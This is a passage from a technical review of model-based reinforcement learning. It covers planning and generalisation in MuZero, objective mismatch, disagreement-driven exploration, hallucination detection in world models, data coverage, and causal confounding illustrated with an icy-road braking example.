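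One likely reason is that the new tasks have new rewards, and MuZero's model had learned to predict rewards only for its training tasks. The agent had to infer the new reward from its recent observations and rewards, whereas an agent in AnyGoal receives a picture of its goal. Anand and colleagues also suspect that the training data cover too little of what the new tasks need, and that a model trained to predict rewards and values keeps mainly the features that mattered for the old tasks.

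### Planning alone does not produce strong generalisation

In Anand and colleagues' comparison, "planning" covers every use MuZero makes of its model, during training and when it acts. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues had already separated these uses in eight tasks in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. On a scale where a randomly initialised policy scores 0% and the full agent scores 100%, an agent that looked only one step ahead in training and did not search when tested reached 47%. Deeper search during training, both to improve the policy and to choose what data to collect, raised this to 90%. Search at test time added the last 10 points, and only two tasks, the board game Go and a swinging robot arm called Acrobot, depended on it strongly.

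Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man and tested them in new mazes. Searching in the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulated sequences per move. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply, which they attribute to errors building up in long rollouts.

Replacing the learned model with the true simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes. But performance levelled off well below that of an agent trained on the test mazes, and it started to fall at 3,125 simulations. The simulator makes no transition errors, so such errors cannot explain this. MuZero's search also relies on a learned policy to suggest actions and a learned value function to evaluate positions, and these had not generalised to the new mazes.

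In another experiment, Hamrick and colleagues exposed the weakness of the value function by replacing tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of what the policy suggests. Performance collapsed, even with the true simulator. The value function was probably least accurate for actions that the policy rarely took, and the search can choose such an action because its value is overestimated, just as a planner can choose an overrated plan.

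This may help explain why PLDM's planner could navigate unseen mazes. It scored plans by their distance from the goal in latent space, so it did not need a value function or policy that had learned the new layout.

### Lower prediction error and better plans

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) showed in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that the model with the lowest prediction error may not give the best plans. Training optimizes a model for accurate one-step predictions averaged over the data, but the agent needs accuracy wherever an error would change its choice. They call this difference objective mismatch.

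Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of cart-pole and 2,400 of HalfCheetah, and compared each model's likelihood (how probable it made the observed transitions) with the reward a planner earned using it. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward on expert data, but there was no clear trend on data spread over the whole state space. In cart-pole, the reward could also peak and then fall during training while the validation loss was still improving, so early stopping based on that loss would have kept the model training for too long.

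They also adjusted the last layer of a cart-pole model to lower its reward without lowering its likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. The altered model predicted almost the same movements as before, except for a small error at one critical moment. Ordinary training does not aim to produce such a model, but the experiment shows that a model with a good likelihood can still earn a low reward.

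Lambert and colleagues first tried giving more weight to transitions near the best trajectory. This improved results with small datasets, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. Performance declined when all the training data came from too close to that trajectory, because the model could not handle small deviations. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys many later remedies and still describes how best to learn the model as an open question. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is often tolerable in a single task but becomes critical when the environment changes.

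Latent models have another problem, because even a perfect predictor does not determine which outcome looks closest to the goal. Suppose an agent at the origin can move to $(1,0)$ or $(0,2)$, and the encoder outputs these coordinates unchanged. The first point looks closer. If the first coordinate is multiplied by ten in both the encoder and the predictor, every prediction is still exact, but the first point looks five times as far away as the second. Sommer and Schilling prove that such a reversal is possible whenever the two goals lie in different directions in latent space.

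Planning success can depend heavily on the distance used to score plans. In Sommer and Schilling's tests on TwoRoom with goals 100 steps away, the cross-entropy method with LeWorldModel succeeded 13% of the time when it scored plans by latent distance, and 73% of the time when it used the same world model but scored plans by a learned estimate of the number of steps remaining. In AnyGoal's two-room variant, three image-based models planned worse even though their prediction errors had fallen.

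### Choosing models by the decisions they support

A closed-loop success rate is the most direct test of a model, but it makes failures hard to diagnose, because each model leads the planner to different candidates and the agent to different states. Lu and colleagues avoid this by giving every model the same 128 candidate plans, frozen from the last round of a search. They execute each plan in the simulator and check whether a model picks a good one.

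A model with lower prediction error can still lead to a worse plan. Suppose three plans have true costs of 1, 2 and 3. One model predicts costs of 11, 12 and 13, and another predicts 1.6, 1.4 and 3. The first model's mean squared error is 100 and the second's is 0.24, but only the first gives the best plan the lowest predicted cost.

Lu and colleagues therefore measure the part of the error that can change the order of the plans, which they call the decision-relevant residual. For true costs $c_k$ and predicted costs $\hat c_k$, it is

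$$\text{DRR}=\inf_{a>0,\,b}\;\max_k\,\lvert a\hat c_k+b-c_k\rvert .$$

Rescaling the predictions or adding a constant to all of them cannot change the planner's choice, so the formula removes both effects and measures the remaining error. The chosen plan's true latent cost exceeds the lowest available by at most twice the DRR. In the example, the first model has a DRR of zero. The second has a DRR of about 0.56, so its loss can be at most 1.12, and its actual loss is 1.

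They then continued training LeWorldModel and DINO-WM on several tasks in three different ways, giving 18 combinations. Prediction error fell in all 18, but the quality of the chosen plans improved unevenly. In two cases, the error on the development data fell by 23%. For DINO-WM on Push-T, the DRR fell by 19% and training closed 57% of the gap to choosing plans by their true outcomes, compared with only 3% and 8% for LeWorldModel on Cube.

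Across the 18 combinations, the improvement in chosen plans had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the reduction in a normalised DRR and 0.61 with the reduction in squared error. The combinations come from only six pairs of model and task, so the difference between the two correlations is uncertain. A simpler measure, the change in how often a model put two plans in the right order, had a correlation of 0.73.

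When Lu and colleagues used such a measure on development data to pick the best of three models trained from different seeds, the median gain was only 0.3 percentage points of the gap. Combining the three models worked better. Their method, Decision-Aligned Selection, puts each model's scores on a common scale, averages them, and adds a penalty where the models disagree. It had a median gain of 1.6 points and beat a single model in 12 of the 18 combinations. Training one model for three times as long made its choices worse in most cases, apparently because it overfitted.

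In closed-loop tests on Push-T with LeWorldModel, one version of the method succeeded 92.0% of the time, compared with 89.6% for a single retrained model. A single model given three times as many candidate plans, and so the same planning compute, reached 89.3%. Across nine comparisons that Lu and colleagues preregistered, the average gain was only half a percentage point.

Measuring the DRR requires a simulator or robot that can return to the same state and try 128 plans from it. Lu and colleagues used held-out episodes of familiar tasks, so it remains to be tested whether the DRR predicts planning success equally well in unseen layouts or under unseen physics.

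## Exploration and the coverage of the training data

MOPO and MOReL keep an agent out of regions where an ensemble of networks disagrees. An agent that can still collect data may seek those regions out instead. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) proposed giving the agent a larger reward for actions on which the networks' predictions differ more.

The model's predictions determine where the agent explores, and the resulting trajectories become training data for the next version of the model. This loop tends to correct errors where the networks disagree, because the agent goes there and records what happens. But if the networks agree on a wrong prediction, the agent has no incentive to go there, and the error can persist.

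Suppose five networks are trained in the three-by-three grid with a wall in its centre, and the wall is then moved to the bottom row. If one network predicts that the agent can now enter the centre (1) and four predict that it can't (0), the variance of their predictions is 0.2, and the agent earns a reward for trying. If all five predict that the centre is blocked, the variance is zero and the agent earns no such reward. According to *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, networks should agree in unvisited places that resemble visited ones. The agent therefore doesn't have to check every patch of a bare floor, but it can also leave a changed place unexplored.

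### Exploring by planning towards disagreement

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues combined this reward with a Dreamer agent in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020). Their method, Plan2Explore, starts with a few random episodes and then repeats the following steps.

1. Train the world model on all the data so far.
2. Train five small networks to predict the next image's encoding from the model's current state and an action.
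3. Train an exploration policy on imagined rollouts, with the networks' disagreement as its only reward.
4. Run the policy in the environment and add the new trajectories to the data.

If network $k$ predicts $\mu_k(s,a)$ and the average prediction is $\bar\mu(s,a)$, the reward for $K=5$ networks is

$$D(s,a)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\mu_k(s,a)-\bar\mu(s,a)\bigr)^2 .$$

Disagreement has an advantage over prediction error in random environments. If the next observation is a coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, even the best prediction has an average squared error of 0.25, so an agent rewarded for error could keep watching coin tosses indefinitely. With enough data, all five networks predict 0.5, so a reward based on their disagreement disappears.

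An agent can also calculate disagreement before it acts, whereas it learns its prediction error only afterwards. Plan2Explore can therefore plan several steps ahead to reach places that should be informative. Sekar and colleagues compared it with a version that looked only one step ahead. On the eight tasks where they tested both, Plan2Explore averaged 637 and the one-step version averaged 227, hardly better than the 218 from random exploration.

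These scores measure how useful the model learned during exploration was for tasks the agent learned about later. After the agent had explored for 3.5 million steps without rewards, the researchers gave it a reward function for each of 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The agent used each function to label its stored data, then trained a policy inside the world model without acting in the environment again. The comparison agent, Dreamer, received the task's rewards throughout.

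| Task | Plan2Explore | Reward for prediction error | Random exploration | Dreamer with task rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 tasks | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |
| Cheetah Run | 784 | 496 | 1 | 889 |
| Hopper Hop | 433 | 390 | 12 | 337 |
| Quadruped Walk | 183 | 368 | 130 | 921 |
| Finger Turn Hard | 271 | 290 | 464 | 436 |

Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's average score, but results varied widely between tasks. Directed exploration was essential on Cheetah Run because random actions almost never make the robot run. On four of the 20 tasks, random exploration did better than Plan2Explore. With only three seeds per method, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

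In another test, Sekar and colleagues let a Dreamer agent collect data only while learning to make the cheetah run forwards, then tested it on running backwards and flipping in either direction. It did about as badly as an agent with randomly collected data, while Plan2Explore did better on all three new tasks. The robot and its physics stayed the same, so this is evidence about new goals rather than new configurations.

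### Choosing which environments to practise in

Plan2Explore chooses the agent's actions, but when an environment has many configurations, the training method must also determine which one the agent explores next. Domain randomisation selects configurations at random, so the agent explores easy ones as often as hard ones. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, instead favour configurations where the model is likely to be wrong.

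They justify this with a bound on regret, the difference between the best possible return and the return of the policy that is optimal in the model. For rewards between 0 and 1, the largest regret in any configuration $\theta$ and for any reward function is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_\theta\,\epsilon_\theta ,$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's average error, measured by total variation, under a policy that seeks out its errors. Only the worst configuration counts. With $\gamma=0.99$ the factor is 39,600 and the best possible return is 100, so the bound says nothing unless the error is below about 0.25%. It supports the choice of where to collect data but doesn't predict how well the agent will do. It also assumes an encoder that represents every configuration correctly.

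The WAKER algorithm estimates each configuration's error from ensemble disagreement in imagined rollouts. It picks a configuration at random 20% of the time and is otherwise more likely to pick those with higher estimates. With three configurations, normalised errors of 1, 0 and −1 and a temperature of 1, it would choose them about 60%, 26% and 14% of the time. The random choices matter because they bring the agent back even to configurations where the ensemble's networks agree on a wrong prediction.

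Rigter and colleagues tested WAKER with Plan2Explore as the exploration policy. In Clean Up and Car Clean Up, an agent pushes coloured blocks to their goals in arenas of different sizes. In the other two domains, Walker and Hopper robots cross uneven terrain. The table compares the version of WAKER that favours configurations with the highest error with choosing configurations at random and with training only on the most complex one. For one task per domain, the "worst tenth" rows give the average of the ten worst results in 100 configurations from the training range. The other rows give average scores across tasks in configurations outside that range.

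| Test | WAKER | Random choice | Hardest only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, worst tenth | 0.711 | 0.397 | 0.240 |
| Clean Up, one more block than in training | 0.530 | 0.329 | 0.475 |
| Car Clean Up, worst tenth | 0.894 | 0.665 | 0.041 |
| Car Clean Up, one more block | 0.767 | 0.598 | 0.676 |
| Terrain Walker, worst tenth | 818 | 749 | 543 |
| Terrain Walker, steeper ground | 660 | 603 | 665 |
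| Terrain Hopper, worst tenth | 342 | 279 | 223 |
| Terrain Hopper, steeper ground | 322 | 260 | 297 |

Training only on the hardest configuration gave good results with an extra block or steeper ground, but failed in some configurations within the normal training range. A held-out test that only made the task harder would not have revealed this failure. WAKER did well both on the harder configurations and within the training range. But on stairs, which no training terrain contained, the hopper did no better with WAKER than with random choice. A variant that favours configurations where the error is falling fastest scored slightly higher there, at 417 against 404.

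Exploration within each configuration also mattered, since choosing the right arena helps little if the agent seldom touches a block. When the agent explored with random actions, WAKER's score with an extra block in Clean Up fell from 0.530 to 0.169.

### When an explored model transfers

Exploration also trains a policy and an image encoder, so when an agent learns a later task quickly, its world model may have contributed little. Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) separated these contributions in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* by comparing a model-based agent, the self-predictive version of MuZero, with a model-free Q-learner that had the same network design. Both agents explored without task rewards, then continued training on a task with rewards.

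They used random network distillation for exploration. A fixed network with random weights turns each observation into a vector, and a second network learns to predict that vector. The agent's reward is the second network's prediction error, which is large for unfamiliar observations.

In Crafter, which generates a new world for every episode, the agents explored for 150 million steps and then trained with rewards for one million steps. The score combines the success rates on 22 achievements and gives extra weight to rare ones.

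| Exploration | Training with rewards | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Model-based | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| Model-based | Model-free | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Model-free | Model-based | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Model-free | Model-free | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| None | Model-based | 4.4 | 8.5 |

The agent needed a model in both phases to get the full benefit. DreamerV3 scored 14.5 in one million steps with no exploration phase, so the pre-trained agent's small lead over it required far more experience. Walker and colleagues also reset parts of the agent before the second phase. Resetting the dynamics model lowered performance, and resetting the learned policy as well lowered it further. Methods like Plan2Explore that carry over only the world model may therefore discard a useful policy.

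The benefit was smaller in the other two domains. In RoboDesk, a robot arm works at the same table with the same objects in both phases. Exploration sped up learning, especially on tasks with several steps, but did not raise the final success rate. On Meta-World's ML-10 benchmark, the later tasks introduced new objects. The model trained during exploration gave only a small advantage, which lasted for about the first 20 million of 85 million frames. Model-free exploration seemed to make later learning worse.

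Walker and colleagues suggest that in Meta-World only knowledge of the arm's movement carried over, and that Crafter's varied worlds helped its agents. Both explanations are plausible, but the three domains also differ in their actions, rewards and difficulty. A cleaner test would vary only how many objects or worlds the agent meets while exploring.

### Three failures in a model of 200 tasks

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) make the stronger claim that world models fail primarily because of gaps in the coverage of their training data. They use "hallucination" for predictions that look plausible but differ from what the environment would do. To study it, they released MMBench2, which contains 427 hours of video, with actions and rewards, from 210 simulated control tasks. They trained a 350-million-parameter model similar to Dreamer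 4 on 200 of the tasks and held out the other ten.

They distinguish three failures, which arise at different stages of a prediction.

- **Perceptual hallucination** occurs before the model predicts anything. The encoder and decoder reproduce the current image incorrectly.
- **Action-marginalised hallucination** occurs when the prediction hardly depends on the action, as with the predictor that learns only a demonstrator's habits.
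- **Scene-diverging hallucination** occurs when a rollout contains a physically impossible event, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Given an unseen maze, a world model's encoder and decoder can put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data. The dynamics model then predicts future states as if those walls were real. Even if it models the effect of walls perfectly, it can lead a planner into a real wall because it never received the true layout. Anyone testing on unseen mazes should therefore compare the reconstructed image with the original before attributing a failure to the dynamics model.

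Reconstruction was much worse on unseen tasks in general. Hansen and Wang measured it by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), which is $10\log_{10}(1/\text{mean squared error})$ for pixel values between 0 and 1. The model scored 38.3 dB on ten of the training tasks and 17.3 dB on the ten unseen ones, equivalent to typical pixel errors of about 1% and 14% of the brightness range.

Better coverage can fix this failure. An image encoder and decoder from Wan 2.1, a video generator trained on far more varied data, scored about 36.5 dB on both sets of tasks. Hansen and Wang's model reached 38.0 dB on the unseen tasks after fine-tuning on new data.

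### The action-shuffle test

To detect the second failure, Hansen and Wang swap the recorded actions at random among the examples in a batch and measure the one-step prediction error again. The result is the ratio

$$\frac{\text{error with shuffled actions}}{\text{error with recorded actions}} .$$

A model that ignores its actions has a ratio of 1. Hansen and Wang count actions as ignored if the ratio is below 1.1.

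This ratio, unlike AnyGoal's action sensitivity, depends on whether the model responds correctly to the action. For the agent on a line, a model that confuses left and right is highly sensitive to the action, but its ratio is 0.5 if the recorded actions are an even mixture of left and right, because a wrong action often produces the right prediction.

The test works poorly if the recorded actions hardly vary, since shuffling then mostly replaces an action with an identical one. Suppose the demonstrator moves right 99.9% of the time, and a model follows every action correctly but has an unavoidable squared error of 0.1 from noise. Shuffling changes the action in 0.2% of cases and adds 4 to the squared error in each, so the average squared error rises only to 0.108, a ratio of 1.08. The test result would wrongly indicate that the model ignores the actions.

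### Warning signals

An agent choosing where to explore can't yet check its predictions against outcomes, so it needs a signal, available before the outcomes are known, that a prediction may be wrong. Hansen and Wang propose three such signals, all from a single trained model.

The round-trip residual, $\lVert\hat z-\text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat z))\rVert$, measures how much the predicted latent state $\hat z$ changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The model generates each prediction by refining noise in several steps, and flow instability measures how much its estimate of the result changes between steps. Inter-seed variance measures how much predictions differ when the model starts from different noise. Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the usual amount of movement in the scene, because fast scenes raise all three.

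On 9,000 held-out sequences from the 200 training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality, so higher signals went with worse rollouts. Hansen and Wang measured quality as the rollout's gain in decibels over repeating the last frame. They also tested how well the signals detect two kinds of failure. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a signal is higher for a randomly chosen failure than for a randomly chosen success, with 0.5 being chance.

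| Signal | Actions ignored | Rollout no better than repeating a frame |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Movement in the scene alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of frames from the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Movement alone detected failed rollouts almost as well as the three signals did, probably because repeating the last frame is hard to beat in a still scene. Dividing a signal by movement also makes it larger in still scenes, so part of the 0.80 may come from how Hansen and Wang defined the signals and the failures.

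The last two rows bear on the claim about coverage. The number of training frames from a task barely predicted whether rollouts would fail. This result isn't decisive, because a thousand frames of one routine cover less than a hundred varied ones do. But nearest-neighbour distance, a common measure of how far an input lies from known data, was also much worse than movement at detecting failed rollouts.

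The round-trip check could miss a new maze that the encoder has already replaced with a familiar one, because the familiar maze should survive decoding and re-encoding unchanged. In practice, the normalised residual was still more than three times as high on unseen tasks as on seen ones (3.8 against 1.1), so most unfamiliar scenes did raise the residual, although those the encoder replaces most completely may be the hardest to detect.

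### Detecting impossible predictions without labels

In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to recognise which next states are possible. The network receives the current latent state and a real next state with random noise added, and learns the direction back to the real one, so it needs no examples labelled as errors. When it receives a world model's prediction instead, a large correction is a warning that the predicted state may be impossible.

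The researchers applied MEND to DINO-WM on Wall and PointMaze and counted the half of the predictions with the larger errors as hallucinated. MEND detected these with an AUROC of 0.80 on Wall and 0.69 on PointMaze, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a simple Gaussian model of valid states. MEND also located errors within the image, which was easier in PointMaze because the errors were concentrated around the agent. The proposed correction reduced prediction error by only 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% on PointMaze.

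MEND checks whether a state is reachable by any action, not whether the given action leads to it. If the agent moves left and the model predicts a move to the right, the prediction may still pass this check. A model that follows the demonstrator's habits would make this kind of error. Alrasheed and colleagues also tried an inverse model as a detector, but on Wall it did no better than chance (0.49).

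This seems to conflict with the success of Tian and colleagues' round-trip check, which also used an inverse model on Wall. The results probably differ because they checked plans that a planner chose, whose actions were too large for the predicted movement, while MEND's test used predictions from recorded trajectories. A signal that works on one source of predictions may therefore fail on another.

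MEND learns which states are possible from about 500 trajectories in the same environment, and both environments are deterministic. In a maze with new walls, what it learned about possible states could be out of date. Alrasheed and colleagues suggest using MEND's warnings to decide what data to collect, but they did not test this or the effect on planning.

### Fifty new trajectories per task

Hansen and Wang used a warning signal, the round-trip residual, to collect data. Their agent simulated many possible 32-step trajectories, followed the one with the highest residual for 16 steps, and then planned again. They collected 50 trajectories this way for each of the ten unseen tasks, and 50 from each of several other sources. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set, together with similar data from ten seen tasks.

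The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and random actions scored 0.118 on the unseen tasks. Rollout gain is again the improvement over repeating the last frame.

| New data | Reconstruction (dB) | Rollout gain (dB) | Action-shuffle ratio | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | −12.5 | 1.29 | 0.276 |
| Agent takes no action | 34.7 | +0.7 | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random policy | 35.8 | +2.7 | 2.00 | 0.228 |
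| High round-trip residual | 36.1 | +3.0 | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 35.9 | +2.8 | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.1 | +3.9 | 2.42 | 0.362 |
| All combined | 37.9 | +4.0 | 2.34 | 0.390 |

New data from any source greatly improved the images. Even recordings in which the agent did nothing doubled the reconstruction score, because they gave the encoder images of the new tasks. Hansen and Wang also tried giving every training task equal weight instead of collecting new data. This made the model respond more to actions but left reconstruction on unseen tasks as poor as before, because reweighting adds no new scenes.

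### Whether failure is a coverage problem

Better coverage improved image reconstruction but didn't guarantee better planning. Fine-tuning on random-policy data raised reconstruction quality by almost 19 dB and the action-shuffle ratio from 1.29 to 2.00, yet the planning score fell from 0.276 to 0.228. Data chosen by round-trip residual gave the same ratio and nearly the same image quality, but a planning score of 0.325. Before fine-tuning, the model reconstructed the ten seen tasks far more accurately than the ten unseen ones but planned no better on them (0.256 versus 0.276), though the two sets may differ in difficulty.

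Hansen and Wang's explanation is that a task needs the model to be accurate in a narrow set of states, which random actions rarely reach. This is sensible, but it changes the claim to one about coverage of the states and actions that a good plan would use. These may be unknown until the task is solved.

A second possible explanation is the policy that supplied the planner's starting point. It was trained to imitate recorded actions, and the planner tried only 32 candidates in each of three rounds. This policy may explain how the model more than doubled the score of random actions on unseen tasks while its rollouts were far worse than a still picture. If the fine-tuning data also changed the policy, expert data could have improved planning without improving the world model, and data without actions could have done the reverse. The results on seen tasks offer little support for this, since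 data without actions raised the score there from 0.256 to 0.316. Testing the imitation policy alone would help settle the question.

The differences could also be due to chance. Each score averages three episodes on each of ten tasks. If scores within a task have a standard deviation of 0.3, each average has a standard error of about 0.055, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.08. The fall to 0.228 and the rise to 0.325 are both smaller than that.

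*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) isolates the effect of coverage better. It trains the same dynamics model separately on two datasets, each with 200 expert demonstrations and 1,000 episodes from a robot policy. In one dataset, the policy episodes come from an early version with varied behaviour, and in the other they come from the final version, whose behaviour is narrower. The image encoder is frozen, so differences in vision can't explain the results. The model trained on the more varied data had lower prediction errors on held-out episodes at every horizon, on both tasks. But the test episodes came from all stages of the policy's training, so they probably resembled the varied data more closely. The experiment also didn't test planning.

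Coverage also can't fully explain these failures if models trained on the same data fail differently. LeWorldModel and Sensorimotor WM were trained on the same task, but only one collapsed on Avoid-T. Nam and colleagues argue that training data can't realistically cover every combination of states and actions, and doesn't need to, because the smaller combinations in their proof can be enough.

Ten factors that each take ten values have ten billion complete combinations. If each factor's next value depends on just three of them, the training data only has to cover $10\times10^3=10{,}000$ smaller combinations. The network still has to learn which three factors matter, which can be hard if irrelevant factors vary together with relevant ones in narrow data.

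Collecting even the necessary data is hard outside a simulator. *PlayWorld* (2026) notes that robot datasets often come from people or existing policies and contain a narrow range of behaviour. It has robots collect varied interactions through autonomous play. Bateman and colleagues choose what to collect by looking for gaps in the data instead of disagreement between models. Their reward for a transition is

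$$\log\frac{q(a\mid s,s')}{\beta(a\mid s)}+\log\frac{\rho(s)}{d(s)} ,$$

where $\beta$ gives the frequency of the action in the existing data, $q$ the probability of working out the action from its result, $d$ the frequency of the state in the data, and $\rho$ its desired frequency.

For the agent on a line, the result always reveals the action, so $q=1$. The first term is about 0.05 for the move that the demonstrator makes 95% of the time and 3.0 for the rare one. If five networks all ignored the action, they would make the same predictions as each other for both moves, and Plan2Explore's reward would be zero for each move, but the data-based reward would still lead the agent to move in the rare direction.

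In tests on image-based manipulation, only this collection method consistently made the model's predictions follow the actions. The method needs a target $\rho$, which Bateman and colleagues set to be uniform over a chosen range of states. An agent can use it to fill gaps within that range, but someone must first decide which layouts, objects and physical conditions the range should include.

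## When prediction amounts to causal knowledge

Better coverage helps a planner only if the recorded outcomes show the effects of the actions themselves. If an unobserved variable influenced both the demonstrator's choice and the result, the model can fit unlimited data perfectly and still give a planner wrong predictions about what its actions will do.

### Observation and intervention

An observational prediction, $P(s'\mid s,a)$, describes what tends to follow when the behaviour policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. An interventional prediction, written $P(s'\mid s,do(a))$ in Judea Pearl's notation, describes what would follow if someone set the action to $a$ regardless of what would normally have determined it. A planner needs interventional predictions because it chooses actions by different criteria from the behaviour policy's.

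Let $u$ stand for everything that affects the outcome but is missing from the model's input, and suppose that its value is settled before the action. Then

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_u P(s'\mid s,a,u)\,P(u\mid s,a),$$

$$P(s'\mid s,do(a))=\sum_u P(s'\mid s,a,u)\,P(u\mid s).$$

The two predictions differ only in how they weight the hidden conditions $u$. If the model's inputs include everything that influenced both the action and the outcome, the action carries no further information about $u$, so both predictions use the same weights and are equal.

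*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) lists three conditions under which prediction amounts to causal knowledge. Consistency means that an action has the same result whether the demonstrator chose it or someone imposed it. Conditional exchangeability means that no hidden factor influenced both the action and the outcome. Positivity means that the demonstrator sometimes takes the action in the state in question.

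The agent on a line met all three conditions when its demonstrator moved left 5% of the time. When the demonstrator never moves left, positivity fails, and the remaining problem is the lack of data on left moves.

No learning method can solve that problem from the recordings alone. Suppose a demonstrator always takes the left of two doors, for a reward of 0.5. The right door gives a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in another, but the recordings are identical in both. Compared with the best choice, a learner that takes the right door with probability $q$ loses $0.5(1-q)$ on average in the first environment and $0.5q$ in the second, so in one of them it loses at least 0.25. Trying the right door once would show the learner which environment it is in. Yu proves a result of this form for a family of environments with two actions.

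### The driver who sees the ice

Hidden causes are a different problem because they can lead to the wrong answer even when data is plentiful. Suppose a driver can see ice on the road but the world model's camera can't. The road is icy half the time. When an obstacle appears, the driver brakes 90% of the time if the road is dry and 10% of the time if it is icy. Braking succeeds 95% of the time on a dry road and 30% on ice.

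| | Dry road | Icy road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Driver chooses to brake | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Braking succeeds | 855 | 30 | 885 of 1,000 (88.5%) |
| Braking succeeds if imposed every time | 950 | 300 | 1,250 of 2,000 (62.5%) |

In the recordings, braking works 88.5% of the time, but a planner that brakes without seeing the ice will succeed only 62.5% of the time. The model has correctly learned how often braking works for this driver, who mostly brakes when it is safe.

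Testing the model on new trips by the same driver never reveals the error, because braking works 88.5% of the time on those trips too. The model's generalisation gap is therefore zero, and a larger dataset only makes the estimate more precise.

A held-out configuration can reveal an error without identifying its cause. On a mountain route where 80% of the roads are icy, the same driver's braking would succeed 75% of the time, so the test would show that the model's prediction is too high. But retraining on the mountain data would only lower the prediction to 75%, while imposed braking there succeeds 43% of the time.

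The mistake matters when the planner has an alternative to braking. Suppose that steering around the obstacle works 70% of the time on either surface, and that the driver steers whenever he doesn't brake. The planner compares 88.5% for braking with 70% for steering and always brakes, although always steering would be better. The driver, who chooses the manoeuvre to suit the surface, succeeds about 79% of the time. An agent that imitated him without seeing the ice would not recover that skill either. It would brake at random half the time and succeed 66% of the time.

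*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) describes the same problem in medical records. A doctor chooses a treatment partly based on unrecorded symptoms that also affect recovery. Statisticians call such a hidden common influence a confounder. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that when there is a confounder, estimates of a new policy's return must use interventional transition probabilities, because observational ones give biased results.

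The simplest remedy is to record whether there is ice. Even if the planner can't see the ice later, a researcher can average the results for the two surfaces, weighted by how often each occurs, which gives $0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.30=0.625$. Another remedy is to let the agent choose some actions at random, which breaks the link between ice and braking. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use proxy variables, which are recorded quantities that carry information about the hidden variable. Their method corrects the expected reward under certain mathematical conditions on the proxies, but keeps a transition model averaged over the expert's behaviour.

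Agents that collect their own experience are less exposed to hidden confounding. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that hidden confounders can arise when the learner has no control over the behaviour policy. If an agent chooses its actions from its own observations and its model receives the same observations, nothing hidden from the model can influence the choice. The model loses this protection if its memory is shorter than the policy's. For example, a patch of ice that the agent saw ten seconds ago can still influence its actions, but it is hidden from a model that receives only the last three frames.

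### Causal confusion

A model can also go wrong when its inputs include the true cause but it relies on something correlated with that cause, an error known as causal confusion. Drivers usually keep the brake pedal down for a while, so a car that has just slowed tends to slow further. If each braking lasts 20 time steps, a model that ignores the pedal and repeats the last change in speed is wrong at the first step and right at the other 19. When a planner evaluates braking while the car is cruising, this model predicts that the car will keep its speed, and it repeats the error at each step of a longer rollout.

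Recordings with more frequent starts and stops would penalise the shortcut, because the pedal is in the data. More recordings of the same driver would not solve the problem with ice, however often he braked. The model that ignores a demonstrator's actions is an extreme case of the same error as the shortcut.

### What an agent must know to survive every shift

Errors of both kinds show up when an agent acts on its predictions, because choosing an action is an intervention. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned causes if it keeps succeeding under enough different changes to its environment.

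A causal Bayesian network represents the environment. It consists of a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision and receives a utility, a number measuring how good the outcome was. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, for example by setting it to one value or shifting it by a constant. A mixture applies one of several such interventions at random.

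The theorem's two main assumptions are that the agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its utility, and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. For almost all tasks that meet them, anyone who knows the agent's optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions can reconstruct the diagram and the probabilities for all the variables that affect the utility.

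A small example shows how the reconstruction works. Frost makes a road icy with probability 0.8. Each morning an agent bets on whether the road is icy, and earns 1 if it is right. We tell the agent that last night, with probability $q$, someone chilled the road to produce frost, and otherwise gritted it so that no ice could form. The probability of ice is then $0.8q$, and the agent should bet on ice once this exceeds one half, at $q=0.625$. An observer who sees the bet change at that value can calculate

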